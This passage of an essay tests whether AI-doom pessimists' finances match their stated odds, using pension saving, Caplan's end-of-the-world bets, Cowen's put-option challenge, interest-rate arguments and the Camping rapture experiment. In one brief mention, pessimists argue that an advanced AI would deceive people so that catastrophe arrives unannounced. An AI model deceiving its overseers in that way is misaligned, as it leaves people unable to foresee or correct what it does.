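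Tallinn answered this kind of criticism in an online discussion. He described his policy roughly as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and gave three reasons for it:

- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. Had he refused, he thought, Anthropic would most likely have taken it from venture capitalists.
- The more money he has, the more he can give away.
- His donations matter more if AI advances quickly.

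If the first reason is right and other investors would have replaced every dollar, his $25 million did not speed up the race, but it probably did not make Anthropic much safer either. He conceded that having investors who cared about safety might have helped the company recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure.

His second reason depends on how much he earns and what he does with it. Salon reports that he has given tens of millions of dollars to the rationalist and effective altruist movements, two overlapping communities that include many people worried about AI. A 0.1% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $1 billion, so even a small remaining stake in Anthropic could pay for far more than he has already given. The profits would have to do more good than the investment did harm, and Tallinn admits it is often unclear whether a project in this field helps or hurts.

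The third reason is that AI shares are a real hedge. They should do best when AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks safety work will need the most money. In a simple example, fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar for safety does three times as much good if progress is fast. An AI investment pays $90 million if progress is fast and $10 million if it is slow, while an ordinary fund pays $50 million either way. Both pay $50 million on average, but the AI investment does 40% more good because it pays more when money is most useful. The reasoning holds whether p(doom) is 30% or 99%, as long as the investor can sell in time to spend the money.

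Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, had declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought would increase the risk. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in its favour. Tallinn said that signalling had given him pause too, and that he had a call with Soares and Yudkowsky about it around that time. It is not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused.

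Dai turned down what could have become a great deal of money, as an employee does when giving up equity. But the two men disagreed about what the investment would do, which is enough to explain their choices, so we can't infer from those choices who had the higher p(doom).

### What MIRI's donors have paid for

Donations to MIRI provide a closer test of near-certain pessimism, because two of the best-known near-certain pessimists lead its work. Anyone who has donated since MIRI announced its change of strategy in January 2024 could see that technical research was no longer its priority.

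Donors kept giving generously even though MIRI was no longer asking people to fund a large technical programme. People who had supported it mainly for its mathematics could have given their money elsewhere, such as to the members of the Agent Foundations team who had left, and some may have done so.

These gifts suggest that MIRI's supporters have some hope for campaigning, or at least prefer it to MIRI's old research. They don't show that the donors share Yudkowsky's odds. Someone who put doom at 20% might fund the same campaign because a treaty looked like a cheap way to lower the risk.

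## Retirement savings, bets and market positions as tests

A career is hard to interpret because it also brings colleagues, prestige and interesting problems. A retirement account brings none of these, and its owner can stop paying into it without telling anyone. Private money should therefore be a fairer test of whether someone's stated credence matches their real one, and Bloom applied this test when he asked the professor about his savings.

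### Retirement savings

At least one near-certain pessimist has answered Bloom's question. Wong (2025) reported in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for The Atlantic, that Soares puts nothing into his 401(k), a tax-advantaged American workplace retirement account. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave Wong a similar rationale.

Less prominent people differ in how they treat their pensions. One Londoner who had grown worried about AI recalled meeting a cheerful alignment researcher in 2022 at whose workplace nobody paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Two readers replied that they still paid into theirs. A third, in Australia, had just seen how good Google's latest model was and regretted every dollar paid in. Somebody also suggested that people working to reduce AI risk could think of their pension as a performance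 bonus, since they will collect it only if the work succeeds. None of these people gave a p(doom) alongside their pension arrangements, so we can't compare the two.

How much should a pessimist save? Suppose she has 30 years of work left and would then live for 15 years in retirement, and that doom, if it comes, comes just before she retires. Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she is spending twice as much. Ignoring interest, and with s for her probability of reaching retirement, she should save this share of her salary:

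s / (2 + s)

A state pension worth a fifth of her salary would lower the share to (s − 0.2) / (2 + s), or to zero if s is 0.2 or less.

| P(doom) before retirement | Share to save with no state pension | Share to save with a state pension |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 27% |
| 20% | 29% | 21% |
| 50% | 20% | 12% |
| 90% | 5% | 0% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0% |

On these assumptions, Soares is behaving as a near-certain pessimist should, and someone who privately put doom at 20% would be giving up a comfortable retirement for the sake of appearances. But someone at 80% would also save nothing, so we can't tell from Soares's lack of savings whether he is at 80% or 99.5%.

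People also stop saving because they expect AI to go well. If AI makes everyone rich, a pension will be unnecessary, just as it would be if AI killed everyone. Someone who puts doom at 20% and such riches at 70% sees only a 10% chance of needing the money, so she should save as little as someone who puts doom at 90% and otherwise expects an ordinary future. How much a person saves therefore depends on how likely she thinks a fairly normal old age is, and optimists and pessimists about AI can both think it unlikely.

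#### When a pessimist should pay in anyway

Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, thinks that people who avoid retirement accounts because of AI are often making a mistake. He argues that even someone unusually pessimistic has a large enough chance of reaching old age to plan for it. Judging by the table, he is right if the chance of doom is 50%, but his argument is doubtful at 99%. His other reasons don't depend on survival. Savers can withdraw the money earlier than most people think, and under American law it is largely protected from creditors and often isn't counted when someone applies for financial aid.

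Many employers also match what their staff put in. Suppose a worker contributes $1,000 of pre-tax salary and her employer adds another $1,000. If she withdraws everything early, she pays a 10% penalty and keeps $1,800 before income tax, compared with $1,000 if she had not contributed. She gains even if she is certain to die at 50, provided her employer's rules let her withdraw the money in time. So a critic who finds that a pessimist pays into a 401(k) should ask about the employer's contribution before drawing a conclusion.

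Kaufman's example was a Roth account, where savers pay tax on their salary before contributing it and none on withdrawals after age 59½. One of his readers calculated that a high earner who withdraws investment gains earlier could lose 47% of them to tax and penalties, compared with 23.8% in an ordinary investment account. The reader was 41 and expected an explosion in AI capabilities well before he reached 59½, so he preferred to save in other ways. He still had Roth accounts, which he treated as insurance against AI progress collapsing.

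Another reader, who worked at OpenAI, thought there was a 50% chance of AGI within three years and wanted his savings to be accessible. If AGI came, he planned to give away large parts of the money, some of it to efforts to make AGI go better. Someone like him could have an empty 401(k) but a lot of money in the bank.

The discussion also raised a precedent, the physicist Richard Feynman's story about researchers at RAND, an American defence think tank, who stopped saving for retirement around 1950 because they thought nuclear war so likely. One participant doubted that any of them had ended up poor, because they were clever people in well-paid work who could start saving again when the war didn't come. If he is right, a well-paid researcher loses fairly little by not saving for a few years, so doing so is weaker evidence of what she believes. Soares, too, could still start saving after leaving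 his 401(k) empty.

### How people spend when they expect to die

It would help to know how people handle their money once they are sure they will die soon. If they carry on as before, the fact that a pessimist lives normally is poor evidence that she doubts her own forecast.

One writer who took up Bloom's anecdote says that people with a fatal diagnosis mostly do carry on as before. By this account, the diagnosis has moderate effects on giving, investment and spending, but apart from medical bills people are surprisingly conservative. The writer attributes much of this to convention, since there are clear norms for people who expect to grow old and hardly any for people who expect the world to end. A pessimist also has a practical reason to look conventional, because a politician is unlikely to trust someone who has just spent his pension on travel and pleasure.

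Studies that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish collected for an essay on AI and interest rates show larger effects. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people who had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them how long they could expect to live. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who learn later. A few papers found that Americans who were more afraid of nuclear war saved less during the Cold War, though Chow and colleagues think research on disasters has severe limitations as a guide to extinction.

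Both accounts could be right, because a person diagnosed at 75 has few plans left to change, while a student with the Huntington's gene still has most of hers to make. The AI pessimists are mostly of working age, so they are closer to the student. They also have less reason to save than a dying patient, who may want to leave something to her children, because they expect their children to die too. So it is fair to expect a sincere near-certain pessimist to save noticeably less than her neighbours. But it would be too much to expect her life to look strange in every other way, because her belief rests on an argument that most of her profession rejects, while the student has a laboratory result and has often watched a parent die of the disease.

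### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

A bet on the end of the world can work if the optimist pays first, since the pessimist couldn't collect afterward. Caplan (2017) announced that he had sent Yudkowsky $100. In return, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI to destroy the world.

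Money that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan says he sees the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) will stay below that level. For Yudkowsky, it is a loan at 5.5% that he doesn't have to repay if humanity is wiped out. Anyone willing to borrow at 5.5% anyway should take it, even if they think AI is harmless.

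In 2026, Caplan made a second bet, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). He paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, a PauseAI supporter, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same 2030 date as in the first bet. Repaying double in less than four years amounts to a real interest rate of more than 18% a year.

The table shows the lowest probability of doom before 2030 that would make each man's bet worth taking. It assumes that he cares only about the money and has no cheaper way to raise it. The probability depends on the yearly return he would want for waiting if he ignored the risk of doom. For Colbourn, the table rounds the length of the bet up to four years.

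| Yearly return he wants for waiting, after inflation | Yudkowsky's bet makes sense above | Colbourn's bet makes sense above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% |

Colbourn's bet looks like the better evidence because he accepted much worse terms. Even if he wanted 10% a year for waiting, the bet would make sense only if he put doom by 2030 at more than 27%. But during an earlier bet, he said he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%. If he still could, that loan was cheaper than Caplan's money however likely doom was, since he would have to repay neither after doom. He had worried that the loan's interest rate could rise and that he could lose his collateral, which may be why he preferred the bet. He had also said that AGI was at most five years away and that doom was about 90% likely if it came, so the bet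 fits his stated views, though 90% is a little short of near-certainty.

Yudkowsky may not have been thinking about the interest. He wrote the terms, which required Caplan, who had won every public bet he had made, to announce that Yudkowsky would strongly prefer the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to help it do so. This is presumably a joke, but even if it is, a $100 bet is too small to be much evidence of anyone's beliefs.

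Higher stakes wouldn't fix the main problem, which is that a pessimist can take out a loan instead of betting. To find out whether somebody really puts doom by 2030 at 99%, Caplan would have to offer something like $100 now against $10,000 later. A sincere pessimist who could borrow $100 for 13 years at 10% would owe only $345 at the end, so she would turn Caplan down and borrow from a bank. One participant in a discussion of the bet first thought that Caplan could make it informative by offering worse odds, but gave up the idea when he realised that Yudkowsky could just take out the biggest loan available.

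#### Why pessimists don't borrow as much as they can

Caplan accepts the comparison with loans. He says that pessimists who took their own view seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so.

The arithmetic partly supports him. Someone who takes out a 30-year loan of $100,000 at 6% will have paid back about $72,000 after ten years and will still owe about $84,000. If the world ends then, the borrower never repays the rest, so a person who was sure of the date and cared only about pleasure would be foolish not to take the loan.

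The near-certain pessimists in this dispute have spent their careers on the small chance that humanity survives, and a large debt would make their lives worse if it does. It would also tie them to a salary in the meantime. Someone who wanted to prevent doom might still borrow to pay for research or campaigning, which Chow and colleagues recommend to anyone who believes the markets are wrong about AI. Colbourn did something similar in his earlier bet, in which the other party sent €10,000 directly to PauseAI. Pessimists who care about the future but have never considered borrowing for the cause should explain why, but that is a question about how they raise money, which Caplan's remark about enjoyment doesn't address.

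### Bets that pay out in time

Simon Lermen, a safety researcher, thinks that even a bet in which the optimist pays up front makes little sense. If doom comes, the pessimist will have had only a brief and mostly useless period to spend the money. If she expects to repay double, she has to set that much aside, which in effect locks up her own savings until the world ends. If she spends everything, the optimist has no reason to expect repayment.

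This objection is stronger against large bets than small ones. Yudkowsky has had nearly ten years to spend his $100 and could presumably find $200 in 2030 without saving for it. One reader suggested giving the pessimist another year after the deadline to earn the money, so that she could spend freely until then. But a bet of $100,000 would face all the problems Lermen raises, so the bets people can make are too small to prove much.

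Lermen proposes betting on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres or an agreement between the United States and China. If a pessimist bet that a moratorium would pass and won, she would expect to live long enough to use the money.

His idea works surprisingly well in theory. Suppose two people are offered a ticket that pays $100 if a moratorium passes, and both think the chance is 10%. The pessimist puts the odds of survival at 90% with a moratorium and 1% without one, while the moderate puts them at 95% with one and 80% without. Both would pay for the ticket with money they had meant to save until the danger was over.

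- The pessimist should pay up to $91. Her savings are almost worthless to her unless the moratorium passes, so she loses little by betting them on it.
- The moderate should pay up to about $12, because he will probably live to spend his savings either way.

A gap that wide would be easy to detect, but it nearly disappears if they would otherwise spend the money at once. A dollar today is then worth a dollar to both of them, and they would pay about $9 and $9.50. The method therefore suits a pessimist who still has savings, but would fail with one who, like Soares, has stopped putting money away.

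Lermen's readers also objected that a bet on a moratorium gives whoever bets against it a reason to block it, and that money might be least useful in the best futures, if good policy led to safe superintelligence and plenty for all. The second objection is another case of state-dependent utility, which would lower what the pessimist was willing to pay for reasons unrelated to her p(doom).

People do bet seriously on AI when they expect to be alive to collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms agreed that August, under which three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, his side should take the bet only if it thinks its chance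 of winning is above 20%. If a boom would make everyone so rich that a dollar was worth half as much to them, that threshold rises to about 33%. The bet doesn't concern extinction, and although it has a deadline, a published measure and substantial stakes, an observer still has to guess how much a dollar would be worth to the bettors in a boom before inferring their beliefs from the odds.

### Cowen's challenge to buy puts

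Tyler Cowen thinks pessimists don't need anyone to bet with, because they can use the stock market. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), he told people worried about AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options.

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share, or a fund that tracks the whole market, at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a fund trades at $100, and $1 buys the right to sell it for $70 within a year. If the fund crashes to $40, the owner can buy it at that price and sell it for $70, making $29 after the cost of the option. If it never falls below $70 and she holds the option to the end, she loses her dollar. Traders call such a put "out of the money", and it is cheap because it pays only in a severe crash. Its owner can't lose more than she paid, unlike someone who shorts a share by borrowing and selling it in the hope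 of buying it back for less.

Cowen told the worriers to keep the rest of their money invested as usual and, if the crash never came, to regard the puts as insurance they hadn't needed. He said few if any of them do this. He doesn't accept their investments in AI companies as evidence, because those can earn a normal return even if the owner's whole view of AI is wrong. He said short positions "reveal your true soul". He suspects that people who won't buy puts know deep down that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

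#### What Chivers and others replied

Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who had said that his median expectation was for AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. Chivers also saw a serious risk that AI would kill everyone, which would make shorting pointless. He is not a near-certain pessimist, but those who are could make his second argument.

Yglesias (2026) made a similar point from experience in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. Most of the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was bullish. They told him to buy Nvidia shares, which he did, and to get a job at Anthropic for the equity, which he didn't. Some recommended large investments in out-of-the-money calls, which, unlike Cowen's puts, pay off only if the market rises a long way. He argued that, for an investor, the belief that AI will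 be enormously powerful matters far more than the belief that it might then kill everyone, and that the opposite of the safety view is that AI is a bubble.

The calls are a good answer to part of Cowen's argument. An ordinary share may do well for someone who is wrong about AI, but an out-of-the-money call expires worthless unless the market rises sharply, so anyone who buys one is taking a real risk on her beliefs. But buying one shows only that she expects AI to be powerful, and nobody doubts that the pessimists expect that. Yglesias found it a little embarrassing that the pessimists' view was so hard to tell apart from optimism.

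Puts are also expensive to hold for years. One person who looked into the challenge examined another investment Cowen has suggested, a fund that gains when traders expect large price swings. The fund lost 90% of its value in about five years, and its jump at the start of the Covid pandemic only returned it to its level of some three and a half years earlier. Someone who bought such a fund more than three and a half years before an AI crisis of similar size would probably lose money despite being right about the crisis.

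#### Whether there will be a warning

Cowen's best reply is that most of the bad scenarios have stages of worry and catastrophe in which an owner could sell her puts well before everyone died. He had argued this earlier in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), where he suggested sending the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering for a few years before the end. Pessimists at a conference in Berkeley had insisted to him that the end would come as a complete surprise, because a sufficiently advanced AI would deceive us. He answered that markets would fall at least partly in advance if events or the pessimists' own arguments persuaded any more investors. Pessimists who expect no early fall are therefore predicting, oddly, that their own arguments will never persuade more investors.

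The blog Strange Loop Canon also calls this odd. An investor makes money on an unpopular view when others later come to share it, but the pessimists are convinced that nobody will find out they were right. The blog asks why they wouldn't buy long-dated puts and replace them as they expired.

This objection has some force against people who are campaigning to change minds. If Yudkowsky and Soares persuade governments to stop the building of superintelligence, shares in AI companies will presumably fall a long way. Puts on those companies would then pay off, as would Lermen's bet on a moratorium, and humanity would still be alive to spend the winnings. But they have a respectable reason not to buy puts. Campaigners who stood to make a fortune from a crash in AI shares would find it much harder to convince a senator that their warnings were sincere.

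For everyone else, the decision depends less on p(doom) than on how likely a warning is. Suppose two people are considering the earlier put, which costs $1 and pays $30 in a crash, and both think doom could come at any time in the next 20 years. One puts doom at 99% but sees only a 5% chance that a market crash would precede it, so her fears about AI make the put worth about 7 cents a year to her. The other puts doom at 10% but is sure that a crash would come first, which makes the put worth 15 cents a year. Neither would buy it for that reason alone, but the less worried person has about twice as much reason to want it. If Cowen judged their beliefs by their brokerage accounts, he would wrongly conclude that this person was the more worried of the two.

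A profit wouldn't prove a forecast of doom right either. If AI shares crashed because investors doubted that AI would earn enough to pay for the companies' data centres, a pessimist who owned puts on those shares could sell them at a profit, but her forecast would be no better supported than before.

### The argument from interest rates

Chow and colleagues ask what investors as a whole believe. Their argument uses a standard equation for the real interest rate:

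r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer money now to money later (which rises with their risk of dying), g is the growth rate of the economy, and σ is how strongly people want to even out their spending over time. People would save less if they expected to die soon or become rich soon, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract their money. So AI should raise interest rates if investors expect it to cause either outcome. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would raise r from 3% to 31%.

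At the end of 2022, the US government was paying a real interest rate of just 1.6% on 30-year debt. The essay concludes that investors did not expect either outcome within decades, or that they were badly wrong. One reader suggested that rates might stay low even if the pessimists were right, because a professional trader would ignore Yudkowsky's forecast, knowing that if he acted on it he would die if it was correct and lose his job if it wasn't.

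This is a test of markets and is no evidence about the sincerity of pessimists, who openly disagree with the markets. At most it shows how cheaply they could borrow. A 99% chance of doom within 20 years, spread evenly, works out to a yearly risk of about 21%. Someone who believes this and considers only her own spending should be willing to borrow at 20% and eager to borrow at 5.5%. If she puts the chance at 90%, the yearly risk is about 11%, and she should still be eager to borrow at 5.5%.

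### An experiment with a fixed date

The offers that Augenblick and colleagues made to Harold Camping's followers in May 2011 remain the best example of a financial test that worked. The economists surveyed 27 people at Camping's Bible study and 29 Adventists. They dropped four of the 27 because two were not followers and the other two, a mother and daughter, had talked during the experiment.

Each person saw a picture of 50 balls marked with sums from $1 to $500, and circled every sum they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. A researcher then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, the researcher drew a ball. A person who had circled the sum on that ball received a cheque for it that they could cash in four weeks. Otherwise, they received a cheque for $5 straight away. The circles had no effect on which ball came out, so nobody could gain by misreporting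 their preferences.

The smallest sum that people would wait for averaged about $20 among the Adventists and $487 among the followers. The lower limit on the typical follower's credence in the Rapture comes from a short calculation:

1 − 5 / (0.71 × 500) ≈ 98.6%

The figure 0.71 is $5 divided by $7, the typical Adventist's discount factor for waiting four weeks. The followers had also told the researchers they were certain, so their stated credence matched their conduct.

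Augenblick and colleagues also used the coins to test their suspicion that people might hold a religious belief partly for its rewards, such as the promise of salvation, and might hold it less firmly if it cost them more. Critics suspect something similar of AI pessimists who deceive themselves. For some people the choice counted if a single coin came up heads, and for others only if four did, a chance of about 6%, so the belief had a higher expected cost for the first group. The followers in that group held it just as firmly. With only 23 followers and a top prize of $500, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers wondered whether $5,000 or $5 million would have changed any minds, but research ethics rules kept them from offering sums large enough to pressure people.

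#### What happens without a date

The Adventists are a better comparison for AI pessimists than Camping's followers are, because they don't predict a date. On average, they put the chance of Judgment Day within their lifetime at about 40%, yet they made the same choices about money as ordinary people in laboratory studies.

They were being consistent. If the 40% is spread evenly over 40 years, the chance of Judgment Day in any given four weeks is about one in a thousand, which should raise the sum they would accept in place of $5 by half a cent. Even a near-certain AI pessimist, who puts doom at 99% within 20 years, should see a risk of about 1.8% in the next four weeks and ask for nine cents more. Researchers could not detect that amount among the ordinary differences in people's patience. A test of AI pessimists therefore has to run for years, during which the value of money, the participants'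 circumstances and their trust in being paid can all change.

What believers do after a predicted date passes also tests their belief. Augenblick and colleagues collected 1,538 posts from the followers' online forum in the month before and the month after 21 May. People on the forum kept defending their belief after the prediction failed. Camping had expected the Rapture to begin at sunset in the first time zone to reach 21 May. Two hours later, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting that the right time was midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone noted that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. The revisions went on until Camping announced on 23 May that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

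AI pessimists who name no date avoid that embarrassment, so their critics can't see how they would respond to it. The closest thing to a deadline is in Caplan's bets. If people are still alive on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation since 2017. He could pay it without lowering his p(doom), since he may think that doom is coming later.
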